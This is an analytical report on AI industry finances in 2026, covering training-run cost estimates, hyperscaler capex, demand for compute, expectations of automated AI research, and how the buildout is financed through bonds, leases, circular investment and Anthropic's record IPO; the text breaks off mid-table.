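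Total pay at the large developers has nevertheless become very large, mostly because of stock. OpenAI's stock-based pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the amount a year earlier. At that rate, an equal split among 10,000 people would give each of them over $900,000 a year on top of their salary. But companies do not share stock equally, and the figure covers all employees, so it is a poor guide to what a typical researcher earns.

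Anthropic's profit figures imply roughly $1.1 billion of stock-based pay in the third quarter of 2026, about a ninth of its compute bill. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, was 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is a profit of about $2.5 billion, compared with an operating loss of $0.6 billion when those charges are included. Donations account for $2.0 billion of the difference of about $3.1 billion, and stock-based pay accounts for the rest.

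### How to estimate the cost of a training run

Developers rarely disclose what a training run costs, so outsiders estimate it from the number of operations. The usual formula is:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is the speed at which a chip could calculate if it never had to wait. Utilization is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The term in brackets is the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, or 3,600 seconds. Dividing the size of the run by that number gives the chip-hours needed.

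A training run of 5×10^25 FLOP, the upper end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would cost about $94 million on Nvidia H100s at $2 per chip-hour. The H100 has a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second in the number format commonly used for training. At 30% utilization it performs about 1.07×10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take 46.8 million chip-hours, or about 98 days on 20,000 chips.

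The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilization and price. With 35% utilization and a price of $1.50, the same run costs $60 million. With 15% utilization and a price of $3, it costs $281 million. Both sets of values are within the ranges researchers consider reasonable. The number of operations is usually uncertain too. The lower end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is a fifth of the figure used here.

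Reinforcement learning makes the calculation harder. In this stage, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, which uses chips less efficiently than the earlier stages of training, so each operation costs more.

### Final training runs take a minority of the research budget

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the formula to compare what three developers spent on the final runs of their released models with their total spending on research compute.

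| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |

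The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. A final run here includes both the initial training and the later stages that turn the result into a usable product. Where a company released both a base model and a refined version, Denain and Wu counted the base model's training only once.

Companies pay for research some months before the resulting model comes out, so Denain and Wu compare each year of spending with the models released in the twelve months that began one quarter later. The length of the delay is a guess, and it matters most for Z.ai, whose spending was rising steeply. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the previous six months. Moving the spending window back by a quarter or two would considerably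 reduce Z.ai's total and raise the share spent on final training runs.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the cost formula 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Each time, they applied the same price and set of utilization rates to all the models, reasoning that market prices and typical efficiency affect them all alike. Errors therefore do not cancel out across models, and the uncertainty is wide. They also give two different ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The appendix's range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

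MiniMax's 22.6% share depends on one family of video generators, Hailuo. MiniMax has not disclosed how much compute it used for Hailuo 02, and estimates of the final run's cost range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the calculation leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them.

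The total for MiniMax is also doubtful. Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for a full year that includes those nine months, so at least one figure is wrong. If the nine-month figure is correct and the company spent at the same rate in the preceding quarter, the yearly total would be about $189 million and the share of final runs about 17%. Z.ai's total is probably too low because it includes only fees to outside computing services, not hardware that the company owns or leases.

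The estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6% of its research compute budget on final training runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of operations, so it estimated the run's cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, or about 80% of what OpenAI spent on final runs. The top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, which would raise final runs to about a quarter of the research compute budget.

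The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and the differences between the companies may not be real. It is much more certain that final runs are a minority of the spending. For OpenAI, that would be false only if final runs had cost five times the central estimate. But the claim depends on what "training" means. OpenAI's own documents classify $3 billion of the $5 billion as training, six times the estimated cost of the final runs. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what that category covers, but it evidently includes much more than the runs that produced released models.

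These are also shares of dollars, not operations. Researchers' experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, need debugging or leave machines idle between tests. If final runs take 10% of the spending and reach 30% utilization, while everything else reaches 15%, the final runs account for 18% of the operations. Estimating a company's total research compute from the operations in its released models therefore requires a smaller multiplier than the dollar figures suggest.

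### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

Before these disclosures, the standard work on training costs was a study by Cottier and colleagues, first published in May 2024. It examined 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. It found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval: 2.0 to 2.9).

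Their preferred method calculated the cost of a training run as the value its hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. By this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Using cloud rental prices instead gave results about twice as high on average, which matters when comparing their figures with the $94 million example above. Extending the trend from GPT-4, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

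The estimated cost of GPT-4.5, the only later training run with a usable public estimate, is close to the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to early 2025, that trend implies a cost of about $220 million, or about $440 million at cloud prices. The central estimate for GPT-4.5 is $390 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected faster growth. He said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, which seems to have been too early, at least for OpenAI.

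The largest developers can now easily afford a billion-dollar training run. At the utilization and price in the worked example, such a run would use about 5×10^26 FLOP. It would cost about 3% of OpenAI's research and development expense for 2026 if spending continued at the first quarter's pace. But having the budget doesn't show that a company has spent a billion dollars on one run, and a developer may do better to spend the money on more experiments or several smaller models.

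The study's estimate of research beyond the final run has held up less well. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, while Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times as much in dollars. The earlier multiplier covers work on one model, while the later one covers all of a company's research, including unsuccessful projects. The broader definition is the relevant one for estimating what it costs to be a frontier developer. By that measure, OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, before any publicly known training run had cost $1 billion.

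## Why do the budgets keep growing?

There are four main explanations. Customers may want more AI than the companies can supply. Each company may fear leaving a large market to its rivals. Developers may expect AI to speed up their own research, which would make computing power more valuable to them. The same equipment may also cost more than it did.

### Demand for cloud computing

Cloud revenue grew fast at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares that growth with the growth in capex. The Azure and Google Cloud figures come from Chittum. The AWS figure is based on sales of $46.0 billion, up from the $33.0 billion Amazon reported a year earlier.

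| Change from Q3 2025 | Cloud revenue | Capex |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS only) | about +39% | +102% |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud; capex of whole company) | more than doubled | +114% |
| Microsoft (Azure; capex of whole company) | +48% | about +30%, or +103% in cash |
| Meta | no large cloud business | +80% |

Alphabet's capex and cloud revenue grew at similar rates. AWS's capex grew more than twice as fast as its sales, so Amazon must be building for customers it expects rather than those it has. Cloud customers cannot explain the increase in Meta's capex.

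Revenue may understate demand, because a company cannot sell capacity it does not have. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply." An executive who has just announced $170 billion of capex has an incentive to say so, and rental prices are a better test. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Rents for existing chips would normally fall, since new chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so a rise this large is hard to explain without a shortage.

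The same analysis identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the shortage. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the 2025 figure from The Register. Much of the growth came from existing customers. According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. By then, about 250 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the previous twelve months.

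Order backlogs are weaker evidence of demand. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $389.9 billion that Anthropic has promised to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, some of which have also invested in it. These promises are future sales for the suppliers. But Anthropic's own customers had committed to buy only about $10.8 billion from it as of June 2026, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The suppliers' orders therefore depend largely on Anthropic's forecast of what its customers will want.

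That forecast is ambitious even in the short run. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has now committed $895 billion in total, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months. That is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

### Most of the developers' extra compute goes to research

Demand for compute comes from developers' own research as well as from paying customers. At Anthropic, research seems to account for most of the recent growth in compute spending. Kahn reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from about $1.0 billion a year earlier. Its total compute and infrastructure expense rose by about $6.6 billion over the same period, to $8.9 billion, so serving customers accounts for only about a fifth of the increase.

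The other four-fifths may include the cost of running models for free users or Anthropic's own staff, so it may not all be research. Kahn describes a separate $9.7 billion as computing costs for research and development. That figure is more than the company's entire compute expense, so it is probably the total research and development expense, including pay.

OpenAI's accounts show a similar pattern. In the first quarter of 2026, its research and development expense, which includes staff pay, was $3.8 billion higher than the quarterly average for 2025, and its cost of revenue was $1.6 billion higher. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

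These two companies do not represent the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably use less than half of the industry's compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Nobody has published how all this capacity is split between research and inference.

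Customer demand can still drive spending on research compute, if customers pay for better models and those models require research. Each improvement also tends to take more compute than the last under the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. But the return on research compute comes later and is less certain than the return on a server that is already answering paid requests.

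### Customers who object to the bills

By mid-2026 some customers were complaining about the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." It also cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% of respondents reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. One consultant told Axios that a client's finance chief had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

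Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which suggests that customers did not cut back sharply, though growth was far below the previous quarter's 144%. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52%, so price cuts explain little of the slowdown.

Competition may explain more of Anthropic's slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical quality during the quarter. Customers who switched to OpenAI would have slowed Anthropic's growth without reducing demand for AI. OpenAI has not published results for the quarter, so it is impossible to tell how much of the slowdown came from switching and how much from restraint.

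Customers switching to cheaper models would matter more for the hyperscalers' plans. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the home-appliance company Mill, told Axios that some open-source models are as good as the expensive ones. A customer who moves to a smaller model may get the same work done with less computing, so usage could grow without increasing the need for new data centers.

### When overbuilding is the smaller risk

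Executives have justified building ahead of demand by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of investing too little was greater.

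A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that a company loses $200 billion if it builds and the market stays small, and forgoes $1 trillion if it does not build and the market turns out large. Let *p* be the chance of a large market. Building is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller:

(1 − *p*) × $200 billion < *p* × $1,000 billion

This holds when *p* is greater than 200 ÷ 1,200, or one in six, so a company can be right to build even if it thinks a large market is unlikely.

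The one-in-six threshold depends on both assumed losses. The $1 trillion figure assumes that one company takes the whole market. If four companies build and share it equally, each stands to lose only $250 billion by staying out, and the required chance rises to 44%. If overbuilding also costs $400 billion rather than $200 billion, it rises to 62%. Amazon's capex forecast for 2026 alone already exceeds $200 billion, so the one-in-six threshold suits the start of the boom better than its present stage.

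The calculation also assumes that a company must build now or never. It could instead build half as much and wait, or rent capacity later, though renting at short notice is expensive at 2026 prices. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the cryptocurrency company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on AI, because a competitor can jump ahead with the next great product. If he is right, early capacity protects a company's position less than the calculation implies.

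### How one company's building raises the others' spending

Rivalry also pushes budgets up. Suppose two companies will divide a $1 trillion market in proportion to their capacity. Each has spent $100 billion, so each expects half. If one spends another $50 billion, it has 60% of the capacity and its share is worth $600 billion. It has gained $100 billion, all of it from the other company, which can win that back by spending another $50 billion too. The table repeats this step from each new level of spending.

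| Each company's spending so far | Value gained by spending $50 billion more | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | Yes |
| $150 billion | $71 billion | Yes |
| $200 billion | $56 billion | Yes |
| $250 billion | $45 billion | No |

The companies stop raising their budgets at $250 billion each. Each company still has half the market, as it did at the start, and together they have spent $300 billion more. If the market had only an even chance of appearing, they would stop at about half that level. The example overstates the waste because it leaves out anything that makes the market grow, such as lower prices or better products.

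Meta's behavior fits the rivalry explanation best. It has little cloud revenue to justify its spending, and by its own account its AI agent, Muse, is not yet profitable. Meta told investors in October that it expects to make Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, which would make it profitable once its revenue reaches scale (quoted in Fitzgerald). Zuckerberg has also promised Meta's AI researchers "industry-leading levels of compute", as Epoch AI notes, and keeping that promise requires Meta to spend more whenever the leader does.

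Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gives a different reason. Asked in October 2026 about the capex that Amazon's growth would require, he called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in." Jassy believes that AWS can grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from the current annual rate of about $184 billion would take growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten. The 18% rate is well below AWS's present growth, but AWS would have to sustain it for a decade.

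This argument rests on expected demand, but also partly on rivalry. Amazon's AI customers also buy more of its ordinary cloud services. If they took their AI work to Microsoft or Google, they might move their other cloud work too. Amazon could therefore lose business by holding back on AI spending, even if its AI services earned little themselves.

Some investors doubt that the sums will pay off. David Einhorn, who runs the hedge fund Greenlight Capital, warned in September 2025 that there was a reasonable chance the boom would destroy a tremendous amount of capital. Share price movements are harder to interpret. After the third-quarter results of 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, erasing $500 billion of market value, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Both companies had missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, and growth in Google's search business had slowed, so capex was only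 one possible cause. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it beat forecasts for revenue and profit and spent less on capex than analysts had predicted.

### The expectation that AI will speed up AI research

Anthropic gives investors a reason for buying compute that does not depend on current customers. It expects its models to do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which the company calls "closing the loop" and does not date, agents would be able to build and train models themselves. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and concedes that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

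Anthropic writes in the November amendment to its prospectus that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures that more capable models require. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amendment, adds that the estimate concerns the next generation of models and that Anthropic does not think any current model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic also admits that its research has sped up considerably in the past without it noticing at the time. It says it does not plan to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

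The company has also made this argument outside its prospectus, which, as IT之家 points out, is written to sell shares. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Faster research need not save money. Anthropic explained why in a presentation to investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed. The company looks for "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train the same model with less compute. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of compute needs only 25. Anthropic could save the other 75, or it could use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. The company says that multipliers build on one another and expects Claude eventually to find them by itself. Every chip it owns or rents would then be worth more to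 it, so a company with these expectations will want more chips.

OpenAI has similar plans. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The paper describes compute as a limit on research that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If agents can write the code for a hundred experiments in a day, how many of them can run depends on the number of chips.

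The agents also use compute. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person, respectively. OpenAI's own cost is lower because customer prices include a margin.

An episode in August suggests that OpenAI could use more compute than it has. When the company imposed security restrictions on its Astra model, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59% within a week. Teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

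How much faster the research is going remains unclear. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company notes they also had far more compute. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The expectation of faster research is also much easier to find among developers than among the hyperscalers that pay for the buildings. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentioned superintelligence to investors in October. The expectation may still affect their budgets through the developers' orders. If Anthropic rents $100 billion of capacity because it expects to automate research, Amazon and Google will record that as ordinary customer demand.

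### Higher prices for the same equipment

Until the end of 2025, higher equipment prices explained none of the growth in budgets. The hyperscalers' capex rose by about 70% that year, while Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed worldwide as in 2024. The two figures cover different sets of buyers, but together they imply that each dollar bought nearly 60% more computing power than the year before.

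Memory has since become much more expensive. It makes up at most half the cost of a server, and servers and networking equipment account for about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending, so memory was at most about a third of the total before prices rose. The table gives a rough estimate of the effect on budgets by applying that share to the 84% growth in the four largest companies' capex over the year, assuming that no other price changed.

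| Rise in the price of memory | Rise in the cost of the same purchases | Growth in what the companies bought |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 78% |
| 50% | 16% | 58% |
| 100% | 33% | 39% |

The only public description of the increase is that it was double-digit, which fits nearly the whole range. In the most extreme case, higher prices would account for more than half of the extra spending. That case is unlikely because it assumes the highest possible share for memory in every server and applies that share to Amazon's warehouses too. Higher electricity prices barely affect these figures because electricity is a running cost, not part of capex.

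Price rises matter more for developers that rent at short notice. Anthropic's compute expense rose by $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total was for short-term contracts. The company has not said how much more it pays for these than for longer contracts. A 30% premium would have added about $1.2 billion to the third-quarter expense, and paying twice as much would have added $2.5 billion. The larger figure is more than half of the quarter's increase, but the premium would explain less of the increase if Anthropic was already paying one in the second quarter.

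When rents for computing capacity rise, Anthropic pays more for the same capacity, but hyperscalers have more reason to build because the return on their next data center goes up.

### Separating the causes

Demand for compute is the best-supported explanation for the growing budgets, because compute rents rose when they would normally have fallen. It is less certain that this demand comes from people who use AI rather than from the developers' own research. Higher prices contributed in 2026 but cannot explain the earlier growth.

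Rivalry and the hope of automating research are much harder to tell apart, because either would lead a company to spend ahead of its revenue. Anthropic cites both when it warns that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. A fall in the price of renting chips would help distinguish these two motives from customer demand. Companies that build for customers would have reason to cut back, while a company that feared its rivals or expected its models to take over research would probably keep building.

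## How is the spending paid for, and can its growth continue?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta used to pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. In 2026 their capex caught up with that cash, and they began to borrow heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic have always needed outside money, and more of it now comes from the companies that sell them computing. Borrowing can keep capex growing, but not by 70% a year for long unless the hyperscalers' cash flow also grows faster.

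### When capex overtakes cash flow

Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' combined operating cash flow with their cash capex in each quarter from the second of 2023 to the first of 2026. Cash flow grew by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%. Suppose annual cash flow is *F* and annual capex is *K*. After *t* years on these trends they will be *F* × 1.23^*t* and *K* × 1.70^*t*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time until capex overtakes cash flow:

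*t* = ln(*F* ÷ *K*) ÷ (ln 1.70 − ln 1.23)

The denominator is about 0.324. If cash flow starts at 1.5 times capex, capex catches up after 0.405 ÷ 0.324, or about 1.25 years. If cash flow starts at twice capex, that happens only eleven months later. Slower capex growth also delays it. Starting from the 1.5 ratio, capex growing by only 50% a year would catch up after about two years.

Epoch AI's combined trend lines for the five companies cross around the third quarter of 2026. Depending on the starting date chosen for the cash-flow trend, the crossing falls between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter. The dates for individual companies vary much more. Oracle's lines had already crossed and Amazon's were crossing at the time of the analysis, while the trends pointed to early 2027 for Alphabet, the third quarter of 2027 for Meta and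 the third quarter of 2028 for Microsoft.

The third-quarter results roughly match the combined forecast. Fitzgerald reports that free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, so Alphabet and Meta went negative sooner than their trends implied. But a single quarter doesn't establish a trend, and Alphabet had unusual costs from a European Commission fine and from buying inventory for the AI systems it sells to other companies.

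The four largest companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $150.6 billion in the twelve months to June. This means they generated about $88 billion less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. They had averaged only about $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so their combined free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was almost certainly negative.

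A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, and Epoch AI notes that all five companies were increasingly profitable. But a company with negative free cash flow has to spend its savings, borrow or sell shares if it wants to keep raising its capex.

### Bonds

A company that sells a bond receives money now, pays interest each year and repays the full amount at the end. A hyperscaler's bond is a claim on the whole company, so Amazon can use its retail profits to repay a bond that funded a data center. Bonds are the simplest way for these companies to borrow, and they now issue far more of them than they used to.

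Estimates of the total for 2026 vary because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | Amount in 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of five cloud companies | $229 billion | to October 8 |
| Bonds of hyperscalers (forecast) | over $305 billion | full year |
| Bonds of hyperscalers and data center developers | nearly $368 billion | to late October |
| Borrowing by the technology sector | about $500 billion | first nine months |
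| Debt related to advanced computing | over $680 billion | to October |

The smallest figure comes from 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Chinese brokerage's research. The summary also says that the five companies issued less than $50 billion of bonds in every year from 2018 to 2024. The forecast is the Bank of England's, as reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The third figure is from 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), which puts it at more than six times the total a year earlier. The fourth is from The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026).

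The largest estimate of AI-related debt issuance is the US Federal Reserve's, which reached $599 billion in 2026. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the estimate covers public deals and some securities that companies sell only to large institutions, but leaves out other private placements. The Fed's figure for the whole of 2023 was $130 billion.

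Estimates of AI's share of the bond market differ for the same reason. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, those from companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report, gives the Fed's figure as about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed counts all borrowing for advanced computing, not just the hyperscalers', and compares it only with the bonds of nonfinancial companies.

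Lenders have bought these bonds eagerly but charge more than they used to. The Straits Times reports that Meta has had to offer more than 7% a year and that riskier cloud companies have paid over 9%. For comparison, the US government was paying more than 5.3% on ten-year bonds, the most since 2002. The largest companies can easily afford these rates. Interest at 7% on $305 billion is about $21 billion a year, or 3% of the roughly $680 billion in operating cash flow that the four largest generated in the year to September.

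Some investors think AI borrowing has raised interest rates for everyone else. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial told The Straits Times that an investor who might have bought government bonds may now buy Microsoft's instead. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. Borrowing then grew further, and by November the Bank thought AI investment might be adding to upward pressure on interest rates. This effect is hard to measure separately because war in the Middle East and higher energy prices were also pushing rates up.

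### Data centers that someone else owns

Meta also finances data centers through separate companies. It owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. It has promised to invest 20% of the cost, about $8.2 billion, which leaves $32.8 billion for outside investors to provide. Meta will repay them through rent, which starts in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana. If all $32.8 billion were a 20-year loan at 7%, the repayments would come to about $3.1 billion a year.

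This arrangement gives Meta the use of $41 billion of buildings for $8.2 billion up front. The project's loans are not Meta's debt, and the rent does not appear as a debt on its balance sheet until the lease begins. Lenders accept these terms because a long lease to a rich tenant should give them a steady income. Their share of the risk depends on the length of the lease and any guarantees Meta has given, so Meta may still bear risk that its balance sheet does not show.

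These promises are now much larger than large technology companies' recorded debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies have $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that they do not record as debt. More than $1 trillion of this is leases that have not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion is guarantees and purchase contracts. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the recorded debt of seven technology companies at just over $800 billion in mid-2026.

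The Bank of England reached a similar total by a different method. It estimates the potential exposure of the five hyperscalers and SpaceX at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes this as existing debt plus leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. It is not an estimate of losses, and adding such commitments to debt overstates their burden, because many fall due years from now. At an interest rate of 7%, a promise to pay $100 billion in ten years is worth about $51 billion today. The companies will also receive computing power, buildings or electricity in return for much of the money.

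### Leased chips

Chips can serve as security for a loan. A financing company borrows money, buys chips and leases them to an AI developer, whose rent repays the loan. If the developer stops paying, the lender can take and sell the chips. Used chips may sell for little, so chip makers often guarantee a minimum value, according to 樊's summary of the Fed's report.

Suppose a chip maker guarantees that $10 billion of chips will be worth $4 billion after three years. If they then sell for $2.5 billion, the chip maker pays the $1.5 billion difference. It would most likely have to pay when demand for AI chips was weak, which is also when its own sales would be falling. The Fed warns that such arrangements can leave companies much more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

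Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease computing equipment, and its partners will find the land and power and run the data centers. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. The suppliers are providing some of the finance, with up to $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

### Anthropic's share sale

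A company that sells shares never has to repay the money, but the new shareholders own part of its future profits. Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the company sold 155 million more shares than it had first offered.

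Press accounts give two totals for Anthropic's IPO. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports $81.3 billion, while Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives roughly $79.4 billion. The first is the value of all the shares sold, and the second seems to be Anthropic's part. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the sale, reports that existing shareholders planned to sell 23.6 million of the shares. At $83 each, those would fetch $2.0 billion, which accounts for the difference.

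Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of stock at the same price. That brings Anthropic's proceeds to about $105 billion before fees, or about $118 billion if the banks running the sale use their option to buy extra shares.

The buyers got little control over Anthropic. The partners' shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, and a company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most questions. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the board. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to around $95 that afternoon.

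### Suppliers that invest in their customers

The $26 billion from business partners is an example of what central banks call circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, reports that the chip maker AMD will buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and supply it with computing capacity worth more than $20 billion. Anthropic spends AMD's investment on computing, and AMD counts the purchases as sales. AMD's own money could fund up to a quarter of the first $20 billion in purchases.

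AMD's $5 billion gives it shares in Anthropic that may rise in value. But if Anthropic ran into trouble, AMD would both lose sales and see the value of those shares fall.

Amazon and Google are exposed in the same two ways, on a larger scale. Both have invested in Anthropic, rent computing to it, buy its models for their own use and compete with it. Nvidia announced a similar plan with OpenAI in September 2025, when it signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

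Circular financing makes the suppliers' sales a less reliable sign of demand, but it can pay for only a small part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The $26 billion of stock and the $77 billion of possible financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon together equal about 11% of Anthropic's commitments. Most of the rest will have to come from customers or other investors.

### What the companies have promised to spend

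Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in its November filing, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion is due between 2031 and 2045.

The proceeds of the share sale would cover the first year's payments with about $35 billion left over. After that, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, compared with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue would have to rise by about 70% to cover these contracts alone, before paying any staff or signing new contracts. Anthropic grew 47% in one quarter and might manage that easily, but it has to pay for much of the capacity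 even if its revenue falls short.

The draft prospectus gives the fullest public account of which contracts Anthropic can cancel. It covered $518 billion of planned spending with six partners.

| Partner | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
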